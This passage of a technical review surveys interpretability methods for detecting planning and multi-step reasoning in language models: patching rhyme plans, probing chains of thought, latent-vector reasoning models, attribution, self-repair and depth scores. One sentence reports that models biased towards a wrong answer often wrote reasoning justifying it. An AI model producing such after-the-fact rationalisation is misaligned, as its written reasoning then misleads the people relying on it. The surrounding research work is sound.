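The way a model splits text into tokens can affect the results of patching. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat the comma and line break at the end of a line as one token, while Gemma 3 treats them as two. A researcher who always patched the token after the last word would patch only the comma in Gemma 3, and Ma and Rui found that patching there had almost no effect.

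The opposite mistake is to test the position just before the rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) repeated the Haiku experiment on small open models and changed the rhyme by intervening at a single token, raising the probability of the injected word to about 46% in one case. But this token was the space immediately before the rhyme, and according to a note later added to the study, intervening at the newline had no effect.

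*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) explains why a result like this isn't evidence of planning. Almost any direction has its greatest effect on a word when researchers add it immediately before that word. When Jacopin injected ten random features into Gemma 2 2B, each raised the probability of its associated word most when injected at the final position, though by far less than the rhyme feature did. At that position, the model also has nothing left to write before the rhyme, so the experiment can't show whether a plan would have shaped the rest of the line.

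Jacopin therefore stopped the prompt at the newline and had three small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, write the whole line. Injecting a word such as "around" at the newline strongly affected the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the original rhyme.

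This failure could mean that the features were wrong, since Jacopin chose them by the words they promote and not by tracing back from a planned rhyme. The choice of feature can matter enormously. In one experiment on Qwen3 0.6B, a different feature increased the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. (The baseline was so low that even this raised the word's probability to only 0.9%.)

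To avoid relying on features, Jacopin replaced the entire newline activation in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in the rhyme word before the newline. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, and this difference could easily be chance. The two newline activations did differ, so the newline held some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't detectably use it to choose the rhyme. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't store a rhyme plan at the newline. It is only weak evidence about models as large as Haiku, which Jacopin estimates to be a hundred to a thousand times larger than Gemma.

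### Whether larger models plan more

The studies of open models seem to give very different answers about how large a model must be before it plans. Much of the disagreement comes from what each one counts as planning:

| Study | What the model had to do | Evidence | Models that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Write code towards a later token | Decodable and causal | Gemma 2 2B, on some tasks |
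| Maar and colleagues | Change its rhyme and earlier words after steering | Causal | All 23, from 1B upwards |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Write "an" to suit a later noun | Decodable and causal | Qwen3 14B reliably, 4B and 8B in part |
| Ma and Rui | Have a rhyme that a probe can read at the newline | Decodable only | Every Gemma 3 size, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 |
| Ma and Rui | Use the rhyme information at the newline | Causal | Gemma 3 27B only |

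Larger models generally do better within each test, but size can't be the whole explanation. Maar and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B didn't use the newline, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did. Nobody has explained why these two Gemma models differ from the others. A model with no plan at the newline could also still plan somewhere else, and most of the 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested responded clearly only at the last word.

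The distance to the planned word matters too. Choosing "an" requires planning one word ahead, while writing a line that ends in a rhyme requires keeping a goal active over six or more words. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the tasks where planning most improves their predictions. They also note that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text always supplies the correct next word even when the model would have chosen badly. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices.

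### Planning within a written chain of thought

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it had already settled on the answer at the start, the written steps might justify the answer rather than produce it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of this on 12 kinds of task, in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller model that they had trained on those tasks. At each written token, they used probes on the model's activation to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

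On tasks that require many dependent steps, the probe could read the answer only at the end. In one task, the models had to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, and they solved it by going through the list and keeping count. In the smaller model, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then it jumped to 97%. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

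On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but these early predictions were usually less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early predictions as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a hidden chain of reasoning. They could still use confident early predictions to skip the chain of thought on 16% of the common-sense questions, with almost no loss of accuracy across all the tasks.

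The probes were also poor at predicting the steps themselves. Except in tasks with very regular reasoning, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, even in the smaller model. Predictions of the total length were good on the counting task, but they could have come from the length of the list in the input, since longer lists need longer reasoning. On a path-finding task, where input length gives no such clue, the predictions were unreliable.

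Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead. The counting result supports a narrower claim, that the models didn't work out the answer silently before writing the steps. A person counting digits also wouldn't know whether the total was odd or even until the last digit, but would know from the start how to proceed. A model could likewise plan its method without knowing the answer.

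The study also used only probes, so it can't show whether the early impressions influenced what the models wrote. Earlier experiments cited by Maar and colleagues suggest that they may sometimes do so. When researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues regard this as planning in the same sense as choosing a rhyme in advance, because the model has the answer before it writes the reasoning and chooses its steps to fit.

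## Checking the tools on models trained to reason in vectors

When a lens doesn't show an intermediate step, researchers usually can't tell whether the lens missed it or the model never took it. They have a better chance with models trained to reason in vectors instead of words. Two methods for training such models, Coconut and CODI, give the model a fixed number of vectors, usually six, between the question and the answer, so researchers know where to look for the steps. Many of the test problems are arithmetic, so researchers also know which numbers to look for.

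### How vectors replace written steps

Coconut and CODI both feed the model's final-layer activation back into its first layer without turning it into a word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) covers both methods with one formula, which in simplified form is:

next input = *g*(final-layer activation)

In Coconut, *g* leaves the activation unchanged, while in CODI *g* is a small trained network. After the last vector, a marker switches the model back to text, and the model writes the answer.

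To train Coconut, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, first taught GPT-2 to solve problems in writing. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until none remained. The training signal came only from the remaining text, so a vector didn't have to resemble the step it replaced. The model solved 34.1% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with neither. When training used vectors from the start instead of introducing them gradually, the model solved only 14.4%.

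Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, instead trained one model in two roles at the same time. As the teacher, the model reads a written solution before the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors instead. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's:

distillation loss = average over layers of |teacher activation − student activation|

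GPT-2 solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems with this method, almost as many as with written reasoning. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's solutions because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. A CODI model's vectors should therefore contain the intermediate results but not necessarily the answer.

### Two intermediate values in six vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, build on an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B with CODI and gave it three-step maths problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The steps are:

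1. 3 + 5 = 8
2. 8 × 2 = 16
3. 8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. The same pattern held across 1,000 problems the researchers made from 20 templates, while most of the other vectors were hard to interpret. But both values were also clearly readable when the model answered wrongly, so the lens couldn't show whether the model was using them.

Patching provided that evidence. The researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell when they had a different one and the replaced vector was the third or fifth. Inserting a different value at the fifth vector also made the model give the matching new answer much more often than inserting a random vector did. Even so, the model didn't give the new answer very often, perhaps because the prompt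 still pointed to the original one.

To test how well the model could answer from the vectors alone, the researchers obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging activations over many versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well. The vectors therefore seem to contribute mainly the intermediate values, but the model also takes a lot of information directly from the prompt.

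### Longer chains with fewer visible steps

Jia Liang and Liangming Pan, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task that can have any number of steps. The model receives a list of numbers and repeatedly updates a running result:

new result = old result × next number + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

For the list 6, 9, 4, the first update gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The task has two hops, and 5 is the bridge state, the numerical equivalent of a bridge entity. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer on such tasks with CODI.

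On two-hop tasks, both the logit lens and linear probes found the bridge state at all six vectors, but neither found the last number in the list at any of them. The model moved that number almost directly from the prompt to the position where it writes the answer, and combined it with the bridge state only at that position.

To check this, the researchers changed one input number, then patched in activations from the original run. When they changed the last number, patching the vectors never restored the right answer, but patching the answer position after the second layer always did. When they changed the second number, which affects the bridge state, patching the first vector restored about 80% of answers, and patching the second restored up to about 70%. Patching the later vectors restored none, although the bridge state was readable in them too. The model apparently reads the bridge state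 from earlier positions and doesn't need the later copies.

Patching the marker that comes before the first vector restored every answer. Although the model was built to reason in vectors, it had therefore computed much of what it needed in an ordinary forward pass over the prompt, before it produced any vectors.

On three-hop tasks, the model usually formed both bridge states, the first early in the vectors and the second near the end. In some training runs, only the second appeared. With four or more hops, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last bridge state, or sometimes the last two. Varying the number of vectors from 1 to 20 made little difference, so a shortage of vectors doesn't explain the missing steps.

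A better explanation is that the task often doesn't require the early results. If the next number is 10, for example, old results of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them. This happens whenever the next number shares a factor with the divisor, 50. With a prime divisor such as 41, every old result leads to a different new one. When the divisor was changed to 41, CODI's accuracy on a mix of short and long tasks fell from 44% to 9%, and even the last bridge state was no longer readable. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 100% with either divisor.

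The model seems to have used a shorter method that works when early results don't matter, and failed when they did. So the short chain that the tools found was probably not just a tool error.

### Whether the answer needs the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how many vectors a model needs by stopping its reasoning early. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with both methods and measured how much of the reasoning each model had to complete before its answer stopped changing. ProsQA is a logic test that gives the model a list of statements about made-up categories, such as "every wumpus is a kerpus", and asks which category someone belongs to.

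| Task and model | Written steps needed | Coconut vectors needed | CODI vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-2 | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 75% | 0% | 1% |

On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. This casts doubt on an influential claim about Coconut. Hao and colleagues made Coconut start writing after one or two vectors on ProsQA, and found that it gave substantial probability to several possible next steps. They concluded that the vectors let the model explore many paths at once, and that this explained why it scored 97%, compared with 77.5% for a model that reasoned in writing. But in their own control experiment, a model trained and tested with identical pause tokens in place of the vectors still scored 96.6%. The vectors may well have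 contained several possible paths, but the model didn't need them to get the answer.

Coconut's advantage on these tests probably comes from its training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three ways (directly, in writing, and with vectors), using vectors made almost no difference on the logic tests. Even on GSM8K, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.9 percentage points to a loss of 2.4. Llama with CODI had the 2.4-point loss, although it had gained 4.9 points in the earlier study of three-step problems. Whether a model relies on its vectors may therefore depend on details of its training.

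Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, are more optimistic. They studied both methods in models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that a linear map could largely reconstruct the activations of written reasoning steps from the vectors. They call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning, and the early ones "causal hubs". Their reconstruction results agree with the other evidence that the vectors contain intermediate steps.

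Their interventions are much weaker evidence that the answer depends on those steps. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Replacing all the vectors with those from a different problem changed only 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95%. If the answer depended on the steps in the vectors, substituting the wrong steps should change at least as many answers as removing the steps. Chang and colleagues changed more answers, up to 24%, by pushing an early vector in a direction chosen to favour a particular answer. This shows that the vectors can affect the output, but not that they normally determine it.

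Other studies also found fairly small effects. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one vector at a time to zero. This changed roughly 10–20% of GSM8K answers in several of their models, and mostly less than 10% of answers to common-sense questions. Models built on stronger base models changed their answers less often. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further and describe Coconut's vectors as placeholders that hide the use of shortcuts. That fits the logic tests well, but it seems too strong as a general account of such models, given the patching results on three-step problems.

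### Recovering a whole solution

Because the logic tests didn't require the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions only on GSM8K. They listed the ten words that the logit lens ranked highest at each vector, then searched the lists for the numbers in a known correct solution, in an order that made sense. They found a full solution for 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model and training method, and for 24–36% of those answered incorrectly. As a control, they searched for five solutions to unrelated problems and found at least one only 2–8% of the time.

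For these figures, the search could take a step's starting numbers from the question. When it could not, its success rate on correct answers fell to 65% for GPT-2 with Coconut and to 8–17% for the other three models, whose vectors mostly held results.

Success also fell as solutions got longer. For GPT-2 with Coconut, it dropped from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, even though the model answered all these problems correctly. Some of the failures came from the tool, because the lens can miss numbers that span several tokens and the model sometimes used a valid solution that wasn't on the researchers' list. Longer problems are also harder, which could explain part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

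Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to recover solutions without knowing them in advance. They took the top number at each vector, worked out which calculations could have produced it, and tested each candidate by changing a number in the question. In the team problem, if the third vector holds the result of 3 + 5, changing the 5 to a 6 should change that result from 8 to 9. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they recovered a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The recovery rate for wrong answers was lower by as much as 62 percentage points.

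This method rules out many coincidences, because a number that appeared by chance wouldn't change in the predicted way. But it tests only whether the number in the vector depends on the question. The model could compute 8 correctly at the third vector and still get its answer without using that 8, so researchers also need to use patching.

### How far the results apply to ordinary models

These experiments test the tools under unusually favourable conditions. The vectors come from the final layer, where the logit lens works best, whereas an ordinary model has to represent the bridge entity in an earlier layer. Coconut and CODI models also learn from written solutions, which may make their vectors easier to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools could fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining, with less influence from language.

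Knowing where to look also prevents many false discoveries. Even with only six vectors to search, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found unrelated solutions up to 8% of the time. A 60-layer model reading a 20-token question has 1,200 combinations of layer and position, and researchers may not know which words to look for. Searching all these combinations for any plausible chain would probably turn up many that the model never used, so the model would seem to reason in more steps than it did.

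The experimental checks should carry over to models trained to reason in vectors better than the success rates do. For example, researchers can change Dallas to Oakland in a question and see whether Texas becomes California at the same place in the network. But they need a candidate step before they can run such a check.

Liang and Pan also trained ordinary transformers on their number task, with no vectors and no written steps. In a three-layer model, the tools could read each intermediate result at the position of the next number, so the whole chain was visible. The whole chain wasn't visible in a five-layer model, which may have learned a method that skips those results or may have computed them in a form that the tools couldn't read.

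## How direct attribution and layer-removal scores can understate depth

Lenses and probes look for an intermediate result. Other tools trace the answer back to the parts of the model that produced it, so researchers don't have to guess which word the intermediate step stands for. However, some of these tools count only the last step before the answer, and others average over so much of the network that an extra step barely changes the score.

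### Who gets credit for "Austin"

Direct logit attribution relies on the fact that the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added. A token's score, or logit, therefore splits into one term for each component:

logit of "Austin" = (*u* · starting vector + *u* · *c*₁ + *u* · *c*₂ + … + *u* · *c*ₙ) ÷ *s*

Each *c* is what one attention layer or MLP added at the final position, *u* is the direction that raises the score of "Austin", and *s* is the factor by which the model rescales its final vector. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls each component's term its direct effect.

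A toy model with two layers shows what this leaves out. Suppose the residual stream has separate directions for "capital", "Texas" and "Austin", and only the last of these raises the score of "Austin". Ignoring the rescaling, the model works as follows:

1. The prompt supplies 2 units of "capital".
2. Layer 1 adds 2 units of "Texas".
3. Layer 2 adds 2 × max(0, Texas + capital − 2) units of "Austin", which comes to 2 × (2 + 2 − 2) = 4.

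| Source | What it adds | Direct effect on "Austin" | Drop in score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 units of "capital" | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 1 | 2 units of "Texas" | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 4 units of "Austin" | 4 | 4 |

Layer 1 has no direct effect on the score, even though the score would fall to zero without it. The direct effects still add up to the full score of 4, so the total doesn't reveal the omission. A researcher who looked only at direct effects would report one step, although the model took two.

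In a real model, the layer that retrieves Texas may do so at the position of "Dallas". The model computes the next word's score from the vector at the final position, so the layer's output at "Dallas" has zero direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared direct effects with the effects of removing layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them had large effects on the answer.

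### Following the effect through later layers

Gradient attribution can account for layer 1's contribution. A gradient measures how fast the score changes with a small change in a component's output. In the toy model, adding 0.1 units of "Texas" would add 0.2 units of "Austin", so the gradient is 2. Multiplying this by the 2 units that layer 1 wrote gives 4, which matches the drop in the table.

Activation patching captures indirect effects without relying on gradients, but it is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion separate neuron activations to test, each of which needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients:

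estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient

This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the rest of the network as a straight line. It can therefore miss a necessary step when the network's response levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case, which in terms of the Dallas question would be:

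score of "Austin" = 1 − max(0, 1 − Texas)

The score rises with Texas until Texas reaches 1, and then the score stays at 1. If the model has 2 units of Texas, a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and Texas gets no credit. But removing Texas completely would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, the remedy proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual value. As Texas goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in Texas, 2, gives the correct credit of 1.

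Even this method can miss a step when the answer needs two inputs at once. Suppose the score equals the smaller of two inputs, with "Texas" at 3 units and "capital" at 1. "Capital" is the smaller all along the path from zero, so the method gives it all the credit and gives "Texas" none, even though removing either one would reduce the score to zero.

Exact patching can also miss one of two inputs, depending on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two cases. If a step needs both inputs and both are missing from the altered run, restoring either one alone has no effect, but removing each in turn from the normal run reveals both. If either input is enough, restoring each in turn reveals both, but removing one from the normal run changes nothing because the other still works. A two-step route could therefore escape detection when a shortcut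 also produces "Austin". *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that an automated search may keep only one of two necessary inputs if it restores inputs one at a time and discards any that seem to have no effect.

These problems also arise in full-sized models. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching often missed components that control attention, because attention weights close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes. The method can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5 add up to 0.5. If attribution patching overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05.

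*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to the component itself. Zhang and Wang reduced the error by adding a second-order term to account for the gradient changing as the activation changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that recalculates this correction at five points along the path cut the error by up to 82%. The recalculation matters for the Texas example because the second-order term, like the gradient, is zero where the response is completely flat.

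### When other components make up the difference

Removing a component and running the model again avoids these approximations, but the removal may change what other components do. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

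Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair by comparing the actual change in the score with the change in the component's direct effect. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the score, but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, then:

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Rescaling may account for 30% of it. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining components count for more.

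It is tempting to picture a backup component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already active. In four open models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They turned this signal down gradually and measured how much other units contributed to the verdict:

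contribution = *b* + *g* × signal

The signal is 1 in the normal run, 0 when it favours neither verdict, and −1 when it favours the opposite one. Both *b* and *g* are fixed for each unit. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, *g* was reliably different from zero in 68 and negative in 52 of those. Those 52 units counteract the signal in normal operation, so weakening the signal also weakens their counteracting effect. The straight line also predicted results at intermediate strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, which is hard to explain if the units only switch on after a failure.

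If removing a component lowers the score only slightly, the component may still have been important, because the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. These experiments measure how far the network restores the answer, but McGrath and colleagues leave open whether it also restores missing intermediate features. If a later layer retrieved the intermediate answer, Texas, after researchers removed the layer that normally does so, a removal score would make the original step look unnecessary. Removal can also exaggerate a component's importance by giving later layers inputs that they handle badly.

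### A depth score that stays flat

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used layer removal to test whether models use more of their layers on harder problems. They calculated a depth score as follows:

1. They chose a position within the answer and skipped one layer there and at every earlier position.
2. They measured how much this changed what each later layer added at the positions that followed.
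3. They averaged these changes over the later layers to get the skipped layer's importance, *e*.
4. They repeated this for every layer and took the average layer number, weighted by importance:

depth score = (1 × *e*₁ + 2 × *e*₂ + … + *L* × *e*_*L*) ÷ (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_*L*)

The score rises if later layers become more important. Csordás and colleagues calculated it for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score did not increase with difficulty or with the number of hops in either Llama or Qwen models.

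They also tested individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's activation at one layer with an average and checking whether the answer changed. On a basic arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and those needed for later steps didn't matter for any more layers than the others. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the network again showed little sign of useful computation.

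Csordás and colleagues conclude that these models do not use more layers for harder problems, and do not solve subproblems and build on the results. They acknowledge that this does not explain how the models solve the problems at all. Their conclusion is also in some tension with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reached 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

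### Why the average can miss extra steps

The depth score measures where important layers are, not how many steps depend on one another. Suppose a 60-layer model answers questions of different lengths using the layers below, all equally important:

| Dependent steps | Layers used | Average layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 and 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 20, 30 and 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | 30 |

The number of steps more than doubles, but the average stays the same. The score could also rise without extra steps if a model did the same single lookup in a later layer.

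Even a step in a late layer may barely change the importance-weighted average layer, because the model does so much other computation. Suppose layers centred on layer 25 account for 97% of the total importance, and a new step at layer 45 accounts for 3%. The average rises only from 25 to 25.6, which would be hard to detect with 20 varied examples.

The score also counts only effects on later positions. If a model retrieves Texas and then Austin at the final position, the second lookup needs to affect only the next word, so the score can miss the kind of step that latent reasoning requires. The score also tends to understate late layers, because a later position can use their results only in the few layers above them. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of the model had little effect on future tokens but were about as important as earlier layers for the current prediction.

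They also found that skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' output relatively little at the current token. This is better evidence than the average against long chains of dependent steps in those layers, although it wouldn't rule out a few small but necessary steps.

### Later tests of the same question

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the study to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared a common-sense test, school mathematics and competition mathematics, and again found that models didn't use noticeably more of their depth on harder tasks. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more either, which makes sense if they do the extra work in the text they write.

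Hu and colleagues defined effective depth in three ways. One marks the layer at which the network stops mostly erasing what is in the residual stream and starts strengthening it. The other two use the logit lens to find where the predictions approach the final output. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on school mathematics, these gave 46, 58 and 60 layers. For one small model, the same measure gave layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition mathematics, and the researchers acknowledge some instability. None of the measures counts dependent steps, so a model could do two lookups or five before its prediction settled at layer 58.

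In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test and partly disagreed. They gave the model short stories about families, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and asked how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The stories required 2 to 10 hops, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to finish its reasoning in one forward pass.

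In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the answer emerging at the same depth regardless of story length. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, it emerged several layers earlier for easier stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in each story and used patching to trace where the model used it. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, longer chains made the models start combining information in earlier layers and finish in later ones. When the work spreads in both directions like this, a model can use more depth while the average layer at which it does the work stays the same.

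The evidence from models without fine-tuning is weaker. These models also tended to move information between tokens earlier in longer stories, but when the stories had more varied relationships, the information did not reach the final token earlier as stories got longer. The logit lens results show only when an answer becomes readable, which could happen later because the model is less certain. The stories also contain all the necessary facts, so they don't test whether a model can retrieve several facts from memory in sequence.

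Other researchers have rearranged the layers to see whether this helps with harder problems. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) reports that when a search could skip or repeat layers for each input, the model used its layers more evenly on harder tasks. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that allowing more repeated layers made more mathematics questions solvable. As with back-patching, these successes show only what the layers can do in a different order, and some may be due to chance.

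### Explaining the difference between Llama and Opus

Model size may be one reason Opus 4.5 showed ordered steps and Llama 3.1 8B did not. Opus is much more capable, and Nanda's team failed to replicate the arithmetic result in Qwen 3.6 27B. However, size can't explain everything, because Llama 3.1 8B had a flat depth score on MQuAKE but showed differences in depth on the family stories.

The task probably matters too. The Opus prompt was a short calculation with a fixed order and a one-number answer. MATH levels reflect difficulty for people, which may not match the number of sequential steps, and MQuAKE questions with more hops may also offer more shortcuts. But the Llama prompt was simple arithmetic as well, so the task doesn't fully explain the difference either.

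The remaining explanation is the method. Erasing a token's activation shows up to which layer the model depends on the information stored at that token's position. If Llama copied all the numbers to the final position by the middle of the network, every number's original position would stop mattering at about the same layer. Llama could then still do the calculation step by step at the final position, where the J-lens found the ordered results in Opus. The weak dependence between Llama's later layers is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

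The erasure test can detect ordered steps in at least some cases. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and found that later steps used later layers. They judged this by eye from four examples, so the check is limited, but it makes it less likely that the test alone explains Llama's flat result.

To separate the three explanations, researchers could run all the methods on the same prompts in several sizes of one open model family. Each prompt would need a one-token answer and a matching prompt with the same number of operations but fewer dependent steps. For example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has three operations that must be done in order, while (4 + 17) + (2 × 7) also has three, but the model can do two of them in parallel. The researchers would keep only the prompts that the model answered correctly, then calculate the depth score, erase tokens, and swap intermediate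 values such as 21 at different layers.

If the swaps revealed ordered steps in a model whose depth score stayed flat, the difference in results would come from the method. If ordered steps appeared only in the larger models, model size would be the better explanation. If all the methods detected ordered steps in arithmetic but not in MQuAKE questions, the difference would come from the task. Anthropic could also compare the methods directly by running the depth score and the erasure test with the original prompt on Opus 4.5, where the ordered steps appeared.

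## How a cross-layer transcoder can turn two steps into one

Direct attribution misses early steps because it counts only the components that contribute directly to the answer. An attribution graph should capture more of these steps because it also shows the links between components. It can still miss steps, though, because it describes a simplified substitute for the model, and the substitute can reach the same output in fewer steps than the model takes.

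### What a transcoder replaces

The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder imitates the MLP with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the following form, leaving out constant terms:

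*z* = ReLU(*E* *x*)

MLP output ≈ *D* *z*

Here *x* is the vector that the MLP reads, *z* lists how active each feature is, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder, a row of *E* that determines what activates it, and a decoder, a column of *D* that determines what it writes to the residual stream. Training minimises:

loss = ‖MLP output − *D* *z*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the activations in *z*)

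The first term rewards accuracy, the second pushes most activations to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from one layer of Pythia-410M in a blind comparison, and for 41 of them found a clear pattern in what activated the feature.

Transcoders also make it much easier to trace how one feature affects another. Ignoring attention, the effect of an early feature *s* on a later feature *t* is:

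effect = activation of *s* × (decoder of *s* · encoder of *t*)

The term in brackets is the same for every prompt. Without transcoders, researchers would have to follow the signal through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

### Why a feature might write to several layers

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one layer's MLP and writes only to that layer's output. A model with 30 layers needs 30 PLTs, and the same concept often appears in many of them. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) names these duplicates as one reason attribution graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes.

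A concept may appear repeatedly for at least two reasons. Several layers may each compute part of it, acting together like one large MLP. The model may also have to keep strengthening it. *Circuit Tracing* notes that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially in magnitude from layer to layer, possibly because later layers outweigh old information with larger outputs instead of deleting it. A concept that the model still needs must then grow too.

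*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed features that span layers. In the paper's example, two concepts each persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three. Using cross-layer features shortens the list of features from 13 (5 + 5 + 3), counted layer by layer, to three. The paper warns that the simpler causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

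A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies this idea to MLPs. Each feature still reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder for its own layer and for every later one. For the MLP in layer 3, the two versions are:

PLT: MLP output ≈ *D*₃ *z*₃

CLT: MLP output ≈ *D*₁→₃ *z*₁ + *D*₂→₃ *z*₂ + *D*₃→₃ *z*₃

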